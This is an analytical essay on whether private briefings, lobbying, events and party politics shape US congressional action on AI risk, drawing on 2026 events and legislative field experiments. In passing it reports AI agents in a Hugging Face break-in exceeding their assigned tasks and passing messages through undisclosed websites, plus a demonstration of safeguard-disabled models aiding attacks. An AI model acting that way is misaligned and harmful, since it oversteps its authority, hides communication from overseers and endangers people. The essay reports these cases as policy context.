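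### AI companies as teachers

Much of the criticism of the AI industry concerns capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry or another organised group because that group shapes what policymakers know or want. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, including steering discussion towards or away from particular problems. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its management of information. Seven thought that policymakers deferred to industry representatives because of their status.

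The experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasized certain goals. These counts show which channels experts had noticed, but a channel that 15 people mention may have less effect than one that seven mention. The counts also date from 2024, when far fewer legislators had an established position on AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, have since catalogued 249 instances of what they regard as capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires a light touch. The last is also a claim about risk, because a company that warns legislators about falling behind China is putting one danger on the agenda while arguing against rules meant to reduce others. The catalogue doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, though.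 Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of Big Tobacco and Big Pharma* that they could not draw a causal link between the attempts and citizens' loss of political power.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had a friendly reception at a Senate hearing in May 2023, unlike the clashes that the heads of Facebook and Google had been through. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributed this to intimate events such as the private dinner Altman had held for lawmakers. If she is right, public hearings are not an independent check on private briefings, because legislators arrive with the impressions they formed at dinner. Comparing briefings with hearings also becomes harder, since similar topics in both could mean that the briefings had little effect or that they strongly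 influenced the hearings.

West also said that executives such as Google's former chief Eric Schmidt were encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress. She called it "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability from the people's representatives to the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also points out that the technology companies advising policymakers have a stake in the outcome, but uses this to warn against hasty regulation, which it says may expose the public to capture.

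Congress really was short of people who understood AI in 2023, convenient as that story was. West's argument works better against what some people infer from the shortage. Few members of Congress could design a medicine or an aircraft, but Congress regulates both, largely by paying for its own expertise. The difficulty of AI is at least as much a reason to hire independent experts as to invite executives.

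Public consultations offer a partial test of the claim that industry wins by controlling information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. For comments of a given length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

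This is good news about public comments, but the finding doesn't cover private channels. A company that can explain its case in a senator's office has less need to cite sources in a written submission. Tran and colleagues also measured what commenters cited, not how agencies used it, and they excluded attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. Their result is therefore consistent with either an industry that has little influence or one that persuades officials elsewhere.

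### The charge against safety groups

Groups that want stricter rules for AI face the same suspicion. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said that this network was drawing Washington's attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes, including extinction. They added that licensing, an idea popular among people worried about catastrophe, could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given one of those companies, OpenAI, a $30 million grant in 2017.

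A fellow has better access than almost any speaker at a briefing. She is in the office every day, she may draft the questions for a hearing, and she can suggest whom the senator should meet. She also fits Hall and Deardorff's theory almost literally, because an outside group is giving an office labour on one subject. An office that asks for an AI fellow probably wanted to work on AI already. The fellow might therefore leave the senator's beliefs unchanged and still greatly affect how much time the office spends on AI, and on which parts of it.

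Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the charge. Horizon says that it takes no side on policy, that the host offices choose their fellows, and that once fellows start they work for the office, not for Horizon. Defenders of such programmes add that Congress needs technical staff and doesn't pay for enough of them, so the realistic alternative to a fellow is often a lobbyist. A foundation at least has no AI products to sell. Wei and colleagues, who were worried about industry, similarly recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for the field. In December 2023 Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through a long-established scientific association.

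These replies answer the suggestion that funders instruct fellows, but they do less to rule out a selection effect. A fellow who already thinks extinction is the most important risk needs no instructions, and if a programme attracts many such applicants, an office that chooses freely among its candidates may still end up with one. The critics, however, have to show that the fellows made a difference. Attendance was thin at the Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, which would be surprising if the network had won Congress over. A fair test would compare the questions, hearings and bills produced by similar offices with and without fellows, starting before the fellows arrived.

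Both accusations may be partly right. AI companies and safety foundations could each have led some legislators' offices to focus on their preferred risks, at the expense of groups that could afford neither lobbyists nor fellows. A tenants' association with a complaint about tenant-screening software, for example, has little to gain when the two compete for influence.

### Being heard and being right

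The critics' argument doesn't establish that access leads to influence. During Kalla and Broockman's experiment, only nine legislators cosponsored the chemical bill, and the share was the same whether or not their offices had heard about the donations. Several of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting. With so few cosponsors, the experiment can't show that access had no effect, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge. But field experiments that test lobbying more directly have also produced null results. Hall and Deardorff could reply that cosponsorship is the wrong measure for legislators who already agree, since the help shows up in how much work they do. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders can count cosponsors much more easily than staff hours.

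A speaker with an interest in a claim can also be right, so a speaker's funding is a better reason to check a claim than to dismiss it. Warnings about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions sounded more speculative in 2023 than they did after the Hugging Face break-in. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the break-in, had worked at Open Philanthropy for years. A senator who ignored her because of that connection would have missed one of the few outsiders who had examined the incident closely. The break-in does not show that extinction is likely, and it doesn't settle how a legislature should divide its time between loss of control and fraud.

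Legislators might not hear a wider range of views even if the private meetings stopped. Tran and colleagues cite research which found that, of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks, only 5% were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side.

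## The case that events and parties matter more: the US Congress in 2026

A third position is that closed-door briefings mostly don't matter, though their defenders and critics both assume they do. On this view, legislators grow alarmed about AI because something has gone wrong in public, or because an insider has warned publicly that it will, and they arrange briefings because they are already alarmed. Their party then decides most of what follows, since it limits which remedies a member can comfortably support and its leaders control the calendar. If that is right, the number of briefings indicates how worried Congress was, but not what caused the worry.

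Events in Congress in 2026 allow a rough test. Between April and September there were private company briefings, a public panel, a serious AI incident, an insider's resignation, a private briefing for senators and a public hearing. The dates are firm enough to rule out any explanation in which a meeting caused something that happened before it.

### Why attention comes in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of when new laws become possible in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public moods change who holds power and what they dare to do. Kingdon thought these three processes run largely separately. Occasionally they line up and a law becomes possible for a short time, which he called a policy window. People who want a law therefore keep a proposal ready and wait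 for a problem to attach it to.

On 15 September 2026, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had introduced the bill before the hacking, which gave them a reason to demand a vote. Companies watch for such moments too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in a blog post, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

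Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, explain why such moments are rare. A small circle of committees, agencies and companies usually handles an issue for years and shares a favourable view of it, so little changes. Then that view turns negative, outsiders and rival committees get involved, and attention rises sharply. Their classic case is American nuclear power, which went from general enthusiasm to bitter opposition. Utilities had all but stopped ordering new reactors before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which shows that a dramatic event can seem to cause a change that was already under way.

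Solender argues that crises are now the most common occasion for the two parties to work together. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the COVID pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. His argument is plausible, but the attack has no obvious connection to semiconductors, and one can find a crisis shortly before almost any law.

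### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House committee staff on models with strong hacking abilities | Private |
| 29 April | Bernie Sanders held a panel with American and Chinese scientists | Public |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face | Public |
| 10 August | Sanders asked three AI chief executives to pause development | Public |
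| 3 September | Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced a bill to ban superintelligence | Public |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon explained on X why he was leaving Anthropic | Public |
| 10 September | Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI; Gold reported on a rival bipartisan draft | Letter public, draft private |
| 16 September | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were due to brief senators | Private |
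| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill | Public |
| 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to Hawley's subcommittee | Public |

The April briefings probably did not cause September's alarm. They were for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and covered cybersecurity and Chinese copying of American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings for House and Senate committees that week. The briefings may well have taught staff a lot about hacking, but the reported subjects did not include AI systems escaping control.

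Members were also learning about the same models from the news. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April. Many members worried about Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Others raised fake pornography, energy use, federal workers' use of chatbots, and military AI that might refuse orders. Extinction was already one of members' worries in April, but they had not settled on it as the main one.

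The break-in came next and led to more private meetings. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in his office. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the invitation to the break-in, which fits the third position well. But Warner's spokesperson would not give the agenda, and Huang's company had no obvious part in the incident, so the meeting may have been partly about chips.

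### What the September briefing could have changed

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which Sen. Bernie Sanders describes as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. The plan for the bill predates the private briefing, although the two men unveiled the bill a week after it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, is dated 3 September, 13 days before the briefing, and already included the permanent ban, a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a push for international agreements.

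At most, the briefing could have affected details or won the bill some supporters. The announcement of 3 September mentioned "a federal regulator", whereas the bill of 23 September would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders might have got the idea for a department from his guests, but he or Casar could just as easily have had it in mind already.

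Coxon's post can't explain the bill either, because Sanders announced it five days before Coxon posted. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story of 10 September, wrongly places the announcement "this week", the week of Coxon's resignation. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, says that the resignation largely motivated the rival draft by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and cites Gold's report. But Gold wrote only that the warnings had jolted lawmakers awake, and called the bill "in-the-works". The resignation probably just made the senators hurry, which is the effect Kingdon would expect.

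The other main steps against OpenAI also came before the briefing. Hawley opened his investigation on 10 September with a letter about the break-in, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Hawley had boycotted the first closed Senate forum in 2023, so he, at least, had become worried about AI without attending it.

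The briefing's effect on the senators who attended is much harder to judge. Curi reported that it would run from four to five in the afternoon. Nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak, which The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted with the executives at the 2023 forums. No attendance list or account by a senator of either party seems to have become public. The closest substitute is an interview with Tegmark, one of the speakers, who told Fox three days later that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) pegged the story partly to a "bipartisan Senate briefing". Tegmark campaigns for stricter rules and had spoken at the briefing, so he is not a neutral judge of how it went. The briefing could also be called "bipartisan" if only one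 Republican had come.

The senators' silence afterwards is some evidence against a dramatic change of mind, since a senator who had come to support a pause could have said so in the seven weeks before the election. But a Republican who had come to support one would have had good reason to wait.

The public hearing on 30 September covered much the same danger. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo told Hawley's subcommittee that AI companies were trying to automate AI research. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. Humans would then, he said, be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, depending on the AIs to explain what was going on. He said the agents at Hugging Face had known they were going beyond their assigned tasks, and he feared that people might not notice when more capable systems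 did the same.

Kokotajlo also complained that METR, an independent evaluator, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He wanted much more transparency, and government action to move computing power away from automating AI research. So senators could hear about loss of control as bluntly in a public hearing as they were likely to from any expert in private. The organiser's interests seem to have mattered more than whether the session was public, since Hawley's subcommittee was already investigating the break-in.

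Some later proposals resemble what Kokotajlo asked for, including the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. In November Casar said that banning recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Many others were also warning about automated AI research, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the hearing had an effect. Still, the influence of hearings is easier to study than that of private briefings, because nobody can compare these proposals with what Hinton told senators in private.

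### How Sanders came to stress loss of control

Sen. Bernie Sanders's own record complicates the simple account that events come first. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed to halt the construction of AI data centers. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez lists surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, though she also mentions an "existential harm" to society.

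The July break-in can't have introduced Sanders to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, because he was already talking about it by 29 April, almost three months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) quotes him telling his panel at the Capitol that rich and powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and ending by calling AI a crisis for "the survival of the human race".

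The Hugging Face break-in may have changed what Bernie Sanders asked for. At the end of May, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) summed up his proposals as a moratorium on data centers, cooperation with China on AI safety and protection for workers. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that on 10 August, after the break-in, he asked Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development and warned that lawmakers would step in if they didn't. He cited the attack when he announced the ban in September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He seems to have already feared AI before the attack, but to have proposed his most drastic remedies after it.

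In public, Sanders mostly credits his views on AI risk to AI researchers and the companies themselves. At the April panel he cited a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His August letter quoted promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous. In September he said that company leaders acknowledged losing control of the technology.

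These sources are all public, so Sanders could have formed his views without a closed-door briefing. But a politician who quotes an opponent's promises is choosing the evidence that will embarrass the opponent most, which may not be the evidence that first persuaded him. If an expert had convinced Sanders in a private conversation in 2025, he might well have cited the same documents.

The April panel also suggests why Sanders chose a private session in September. He had complained that there was "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, but the public panel drew mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI. Few Republican senators would have wanted to be seen attending such an event on a livestream. A private briefing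 with no Chinese speakers removed most of the political risk of attending, which is a practical reason to meet privately even if the briefing changed nothing.

### How AI became a party issue

The third position is also about parties, and the most detailed evidence on them comes from state legislatures. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combine a survey of state legislators with case studies of four AI measures that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 responses from 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. About 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

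The parties agreed about AI in general, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans saying that its social and ethical risks were a major concern. They split when asked about particular uses or remedies.

| Share of state legislators | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| See more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
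| See more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| See more risk than benefit in autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The Democratic column covers only about 43 people, and legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The smaller gaps could easily be noise, but the larger ones are believable because they match the parties' existing views on policing, defence and regulation.

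The case studies follow the same pattern. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first presented the bill as a remedy for racial bias. After opponents objected, supporters dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias and argued for transparency alone, and the bill passed unanimously. That same year, Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race drew Republican opposition. A Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021, with business groups on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.

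Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a new issue starts out nonpartisan. It becomes partisan when people define the problem in terms already associated with one party, propose tools a party already dislikes, or bring in groups a party already distrusts. Advocates can delay this by choosing which existing policy field to attach the issue to, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Colorado restricted facial recognition in 2022 with some Republican votes after supporters had tied the issue to schools as well as the police. Six academics had also backed the bill, whereas none had testified on insurance the year before.

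The choice of speakers at a briefing can make an issue partisan. In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did as sources of advice. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. A briefing by researchers without executives, like Sanders's in September, might therefore be acceptable to both parties, though some Republicans would want companies included. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and none of the four measures dealt with loss of control.

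The reaction to Coxon in September 2026 split partly along party lines. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation. But concern about AI also crossed party lines. Hawley, a Republican, led the investigation of OpenAI, and Sanders shared a conference programme with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, as CBS News reported in *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*. Many Democrats were wary of Sanders's position. Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they backed his call to stop building uncontrollable machines, and only one answered directly, according to *2028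 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Party leaders' control of the calendar explains more than members' party labels do. On 11 September the House had only four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centers. Several Democrats were describing AI as a job for 2027, when they hoped to hold the majority. A House member who was completely convinced by a briefing that month could still have had nothing to vote on.

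Even a leader's support was not enough in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Thune was working on the draft with Klobuchar and Cruz. Cruz said it was meant to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are more familiar than machines escaping control and easier for Republicans to act on. Democrats, Anthropic and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). An Illinois Democrat had made a similar complaint about the 2019 hiring law, arguing that a weak rule could give employers cover to use AI. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

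Trump's position later softened a little. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In early December several ambitious AI proposals were pending in Congress, but the Senate Banking Committee spent its hearing with Huang mainly on chip exports to China. Loss of control now appeared in bills and speeches, but the older worry about China remained.

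### An event needs an interpreter

People who think briefings matter can reasonably reply that legislators need help interpreting events. Someone had to persuade them to treat the break-in at Hugging Face as more than ordinary hacking.

The timing gives this reply some support. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, but the rush of demands in Congress came seven weeks later, after Coxon's post. In his most quoted line, which described no new incident, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the decade was out, and several Anthropic employees publicly agreed, as Solender reported. The summer break may explain part of the delay, since Congress was still away when he posted. Fresh news about the agents also came out that week, when six research groups said the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed websites to pass messages. Still, many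 members reacted to what an insider said about the danger. But he said it in public, so his case supports the argument for interpreters better than the argument for closed doors.

A briefing can also be the event that changes legislators' views. In the same week of April as the company briefings, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of how AI models with their safeguards disabled could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters afterward that it was "very scary" and that guardrails were needed. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". Committee members told Axios that the session had given them a new sense of urgency about regulating AI.

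This is the best evidence from 2026 that a briefing changed how legislators talked about AI. They came away worried about misuse, the risk they had just seen, which is what critics of selective access would predict. But they made these remarks to reporters right after a frightening demonstration, and nobody seems to have checked whether the worry lasted. Five months later, House leaders from Pfluger and Ogles's own party still showed no sign of hurrying.

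Private access may matter most once an event has made legislators want a bill. In September, AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on the text of the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft, which the public had not seen. According to LaCasse, OpenAI emailed congressional offices the day after Coxon's post to urge them to pass AI safety legislation. Events like Coxon's post and the incident with agents at Hugging Face do not supply the text of a bill, so when Congress suddenly wants one, people who already have a draft and a contact in the right office have a large advantage. Events may therefore determine when Congress looks at AI, but access still affects which risks a bill covers.

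Interpreters can also fail. One committee's senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously to be candid, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who "come to me with extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker seems to have heard such warnings in person and trusted the speakers less as a result. They also favoured a special committee on AI, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn so much about the subject.

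One anonymous remark can't show how common this reaction is. But if it is common, an alarming briefing could persuade some legislators in the room and put off others, and a list of the bill's new supporters would show only the first group.

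## Whether a briefing changes what a legislator does: the experiments

A researcher can measure the effect of a single briefing, which the events of 2026 can't show, by choosing at random which legislators to brief. The briefed and unbriefed groups then see the same headlines and answer to the same party leaders. If the briefed group later behaves differently, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance, the briefing is the likely cause. Political scientists have run such experiments in American state legislatures, in Congress and in Vietnam, though most measured legislators' positions rather than their beliefs.

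### Four veterans' bills in fifteen minutes

In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student in political science, became an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in the legislature of a Southern state he does not name. He prepared notes on 16 bills meant to help veterans and randomly chose four for each of 76 members of the lower house. All 76 agreed to meet, and he briefed 74 of them in person, according to his thesis, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018). Each legislator got a one-page summary of each bill and about 15 minutes of discussion.

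One of the bills concerned students training to become military officers. Their extra courses counted towards a cap on a state scholarship, so some lost the scholarship a semester or two before they graduated. The bill would have exempted those courses, but it would have cost more than $200,000 a year, and it failed. Most of the 16 bills were similarly sympathetic, technical and not very partisan. Legislators also heard little about them from anyone else. The house had no veterans committee, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans.

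Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing (41 of 304 cases) and 8.1% of the others (74 of 912). After adjusting for each bill's popularity and how readily each legislator signed bills, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate could be by chance, was 1.7 points. As a rule of thumb, an effect at least twice its standard error is hard to attribute to chance, and this one was about three times.

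The briefings produced about one extra cosponsor for every twenty held, Zelizer explained in the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports the same result as a 60% increase in cosponsorship. The percentage sounds much bigger because so few legislators cosponsor any given bill.

Zelizer concluded that the briefings taught legislators something they did not pick up elsewhere, rather than just reminding them that a bill existed. He looked separately at the six bills that reached a floor vote, which every member had presumably heard of by then, and found about the same effect as for the other ten.

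One bill contained a drafting error that led powerful lobbyists to oppose it, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefings. The sponsor later fixed the error and asked for cosponsors on the floor. Among legislators who had not been briefed on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those who had been briefed. These numbers are shaky, because Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact and only about a quarter of the 76 legislators had heard his criticism. If they are right, some legislators were still acting on criticism that was no longer true. That would be a bigger problem with a fast-moving subject like AI.

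The briefings increased cosponsorship almost entirely among legislators who were already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At the average level of agreement, a briefing roughly doubled the cosponsorship rate, from 5.1% to 10.7%, but at low levels it made little difference. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside help mostly lets legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. Zelizer concludes that better information drove legislators further apart.

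He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on an issue as familiar as Obamacare. In 2023 AI was still new enough to resemble the veterans' bills, but by September 2026 it was becoming more like health care. A briefing that might have persuaded one senator in twenty in 2023 would probably have persuaded fewer by then.

### What office-mates pick up

Zelizer went back in 2016 and repeated the experiment with 81 legislators and 16 bills. Most legislators shared a suite, with a private office for each of them and a common room for their assistants. He had spent the previous session at a desk in one of those common rooms, listening to the assistants trade news, and he suspected that information from briefings spread that way. This time he never briefed two office-mates on the same bill, so he could see whether the unbriefed one also changed position.

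Combining both years, Zelizer estimated that the effect on an office-mate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator he briefed. For every five legislators the briefings persuaded, about three more followed. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), he takes this as a reason to study legislatures as groups rather than as collections of individuals.

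The 60% figure is a rough estimate. In the thesis it was 79%, based on effects of 4.5 points on the person briefed and 3.5 points on the office-mate, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6. With errors that large, the true ratio could easily be half or twice the estimate. The thesis also found the office-mate effect only for bills that reached the floor (8.6 points, against 0.3 for bills that died in committee). That would make sense if legislators ask a colleague for advice only when they are about to vote.

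A closed briefing therefore probably reaches more people than the senators who attend it. But no legislator in the experiment shared an office with a member of the other party, so whatever spread between office-mates stayed within a party.

### Talking bills over with the other party

Another experiment in Zelizer's thesis bears on the argument that legislators learn more when few people are watching. The Bipartisan Freshman Caucus, a group of 16 first-term legislators, held meetings that were open to the public but that the press and activists ignored. Each member offered at least two bills, 45 in all, and the caucus's staff picked one per member at random. Members learned which bill they would present only after the meeting had begun, so nobody could decide whether to attend based on the topic. Nine members attended and presented. The experiment compared their selected bills with the others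 they had offered, 25 bills in total.

The bills the group discussed gained support mainly from the party opposite the sponsor's. Among opposite-party members who attended the meetings, 38% cosponsored a bill selected for discussion and 10% cosponsored one that was passed over. Across the whole house, including the many legislators who did not attend, support from the opposite party rose by 4.4 percentage points from a base of 3.9%, with a standard error of 2.5. Support from the sponsor's own party did not change. Zelizer's explanation is that legislators know least about the other side's bills, so they have the most to learn about them.

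His one-to-one briefings had mostly moved people who already agreed with the sponsor, so the results of the two experiments conflict. One possible reason is that the caucus members heard the case from the sponsor and could ask questions directly. But the evidence from the caucus is also weaker. Only eight of the bills came to a vote, and the effect on votes from the other party was 10 points in the raw figures and 35 after adjustment for ideology. These estimates are too far apart to put much weight on either. Discussing a bill had no visible effect on whether it passed, though 25 bills are too few to tell. The members had also chosen bills they thought suitable for a bipartisan conversation.

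The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of privacy either, because Zelizer did not compare these quiet meetings with televised ones. A bill from outside the experiment shows what can go wrong without an audience. A first-term Democrat told the caucus about his plan to require car booster seats for children up to age twelve, and a Republican who was there signed on. The bill passed the senate unanimously and won two-thirds of the house. Then Tea Party activists heard about it, conservative radio took up the story, and the legislature recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it. The Republican withdrew his name, and other members went after the sponsor's remaining bills. Legislators had not considered how angry voters would be, either in the caucus or in the committees and floor debates that followed.

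### When a lobbyist gives the briefing

Most people who brief legislators about AI represent a company or a cause. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested messengers of this kind in *The Limits of Lobbying*. Three real lobbyists in two state legislatures each gave factual information about pending bills to randomly selected legislators.

| Experiment | How the lobbyist made contact | Measure of support | Without the lobbyist's information | With it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
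|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, veterans' bills, 81 legislators | Meeting in the legislator's office | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2016, higher education funding, 210 legislators | Two emails | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 2017, the same funding, 206 legislators | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 2018, student aid, 196 legislators | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

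None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The three email experiments provide little evidence about closed-door briefings, since legislators can delete an email and few of them tweet about budget items. In 2018 nobody in either group tweeted, so counting tweets could not have revealed a difference in belief. One legislator answered a lobbyist's email with "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Such help is worth more to a college than a tweet, but the results did not include it.

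The 2016 experiment on veterans' bills is much closer to a briefing. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature, raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. A legislative staffer gave the same information to another random group, and 26.7% of those cases ended in cosponsorship. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

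The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The random draw had given the staffer more than his share of two popular bills that many legislators would have signed anyway. Once Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell from over 10 points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise. The adjusted gap between the staffer and the lobbyist is about 5 points, and its standard error must be nearly 4.

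The test also took place in the second year of Zelizer's own study, and the staffer was Zelizer, who had briefed many of the same people the year before. The contrast is therefore between two individuals, one of whom had designed the research and was already familiar to many of the people he briefed. The adjusted estimates in Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) give another reason for caution. They indicate that the lobbyist moved the legislators he met by 0.7 points but their office-mates by 4.4. Legislators would be unlikely to pick up a view that their office-mates had not adopted, so chance is the most likely explanation.

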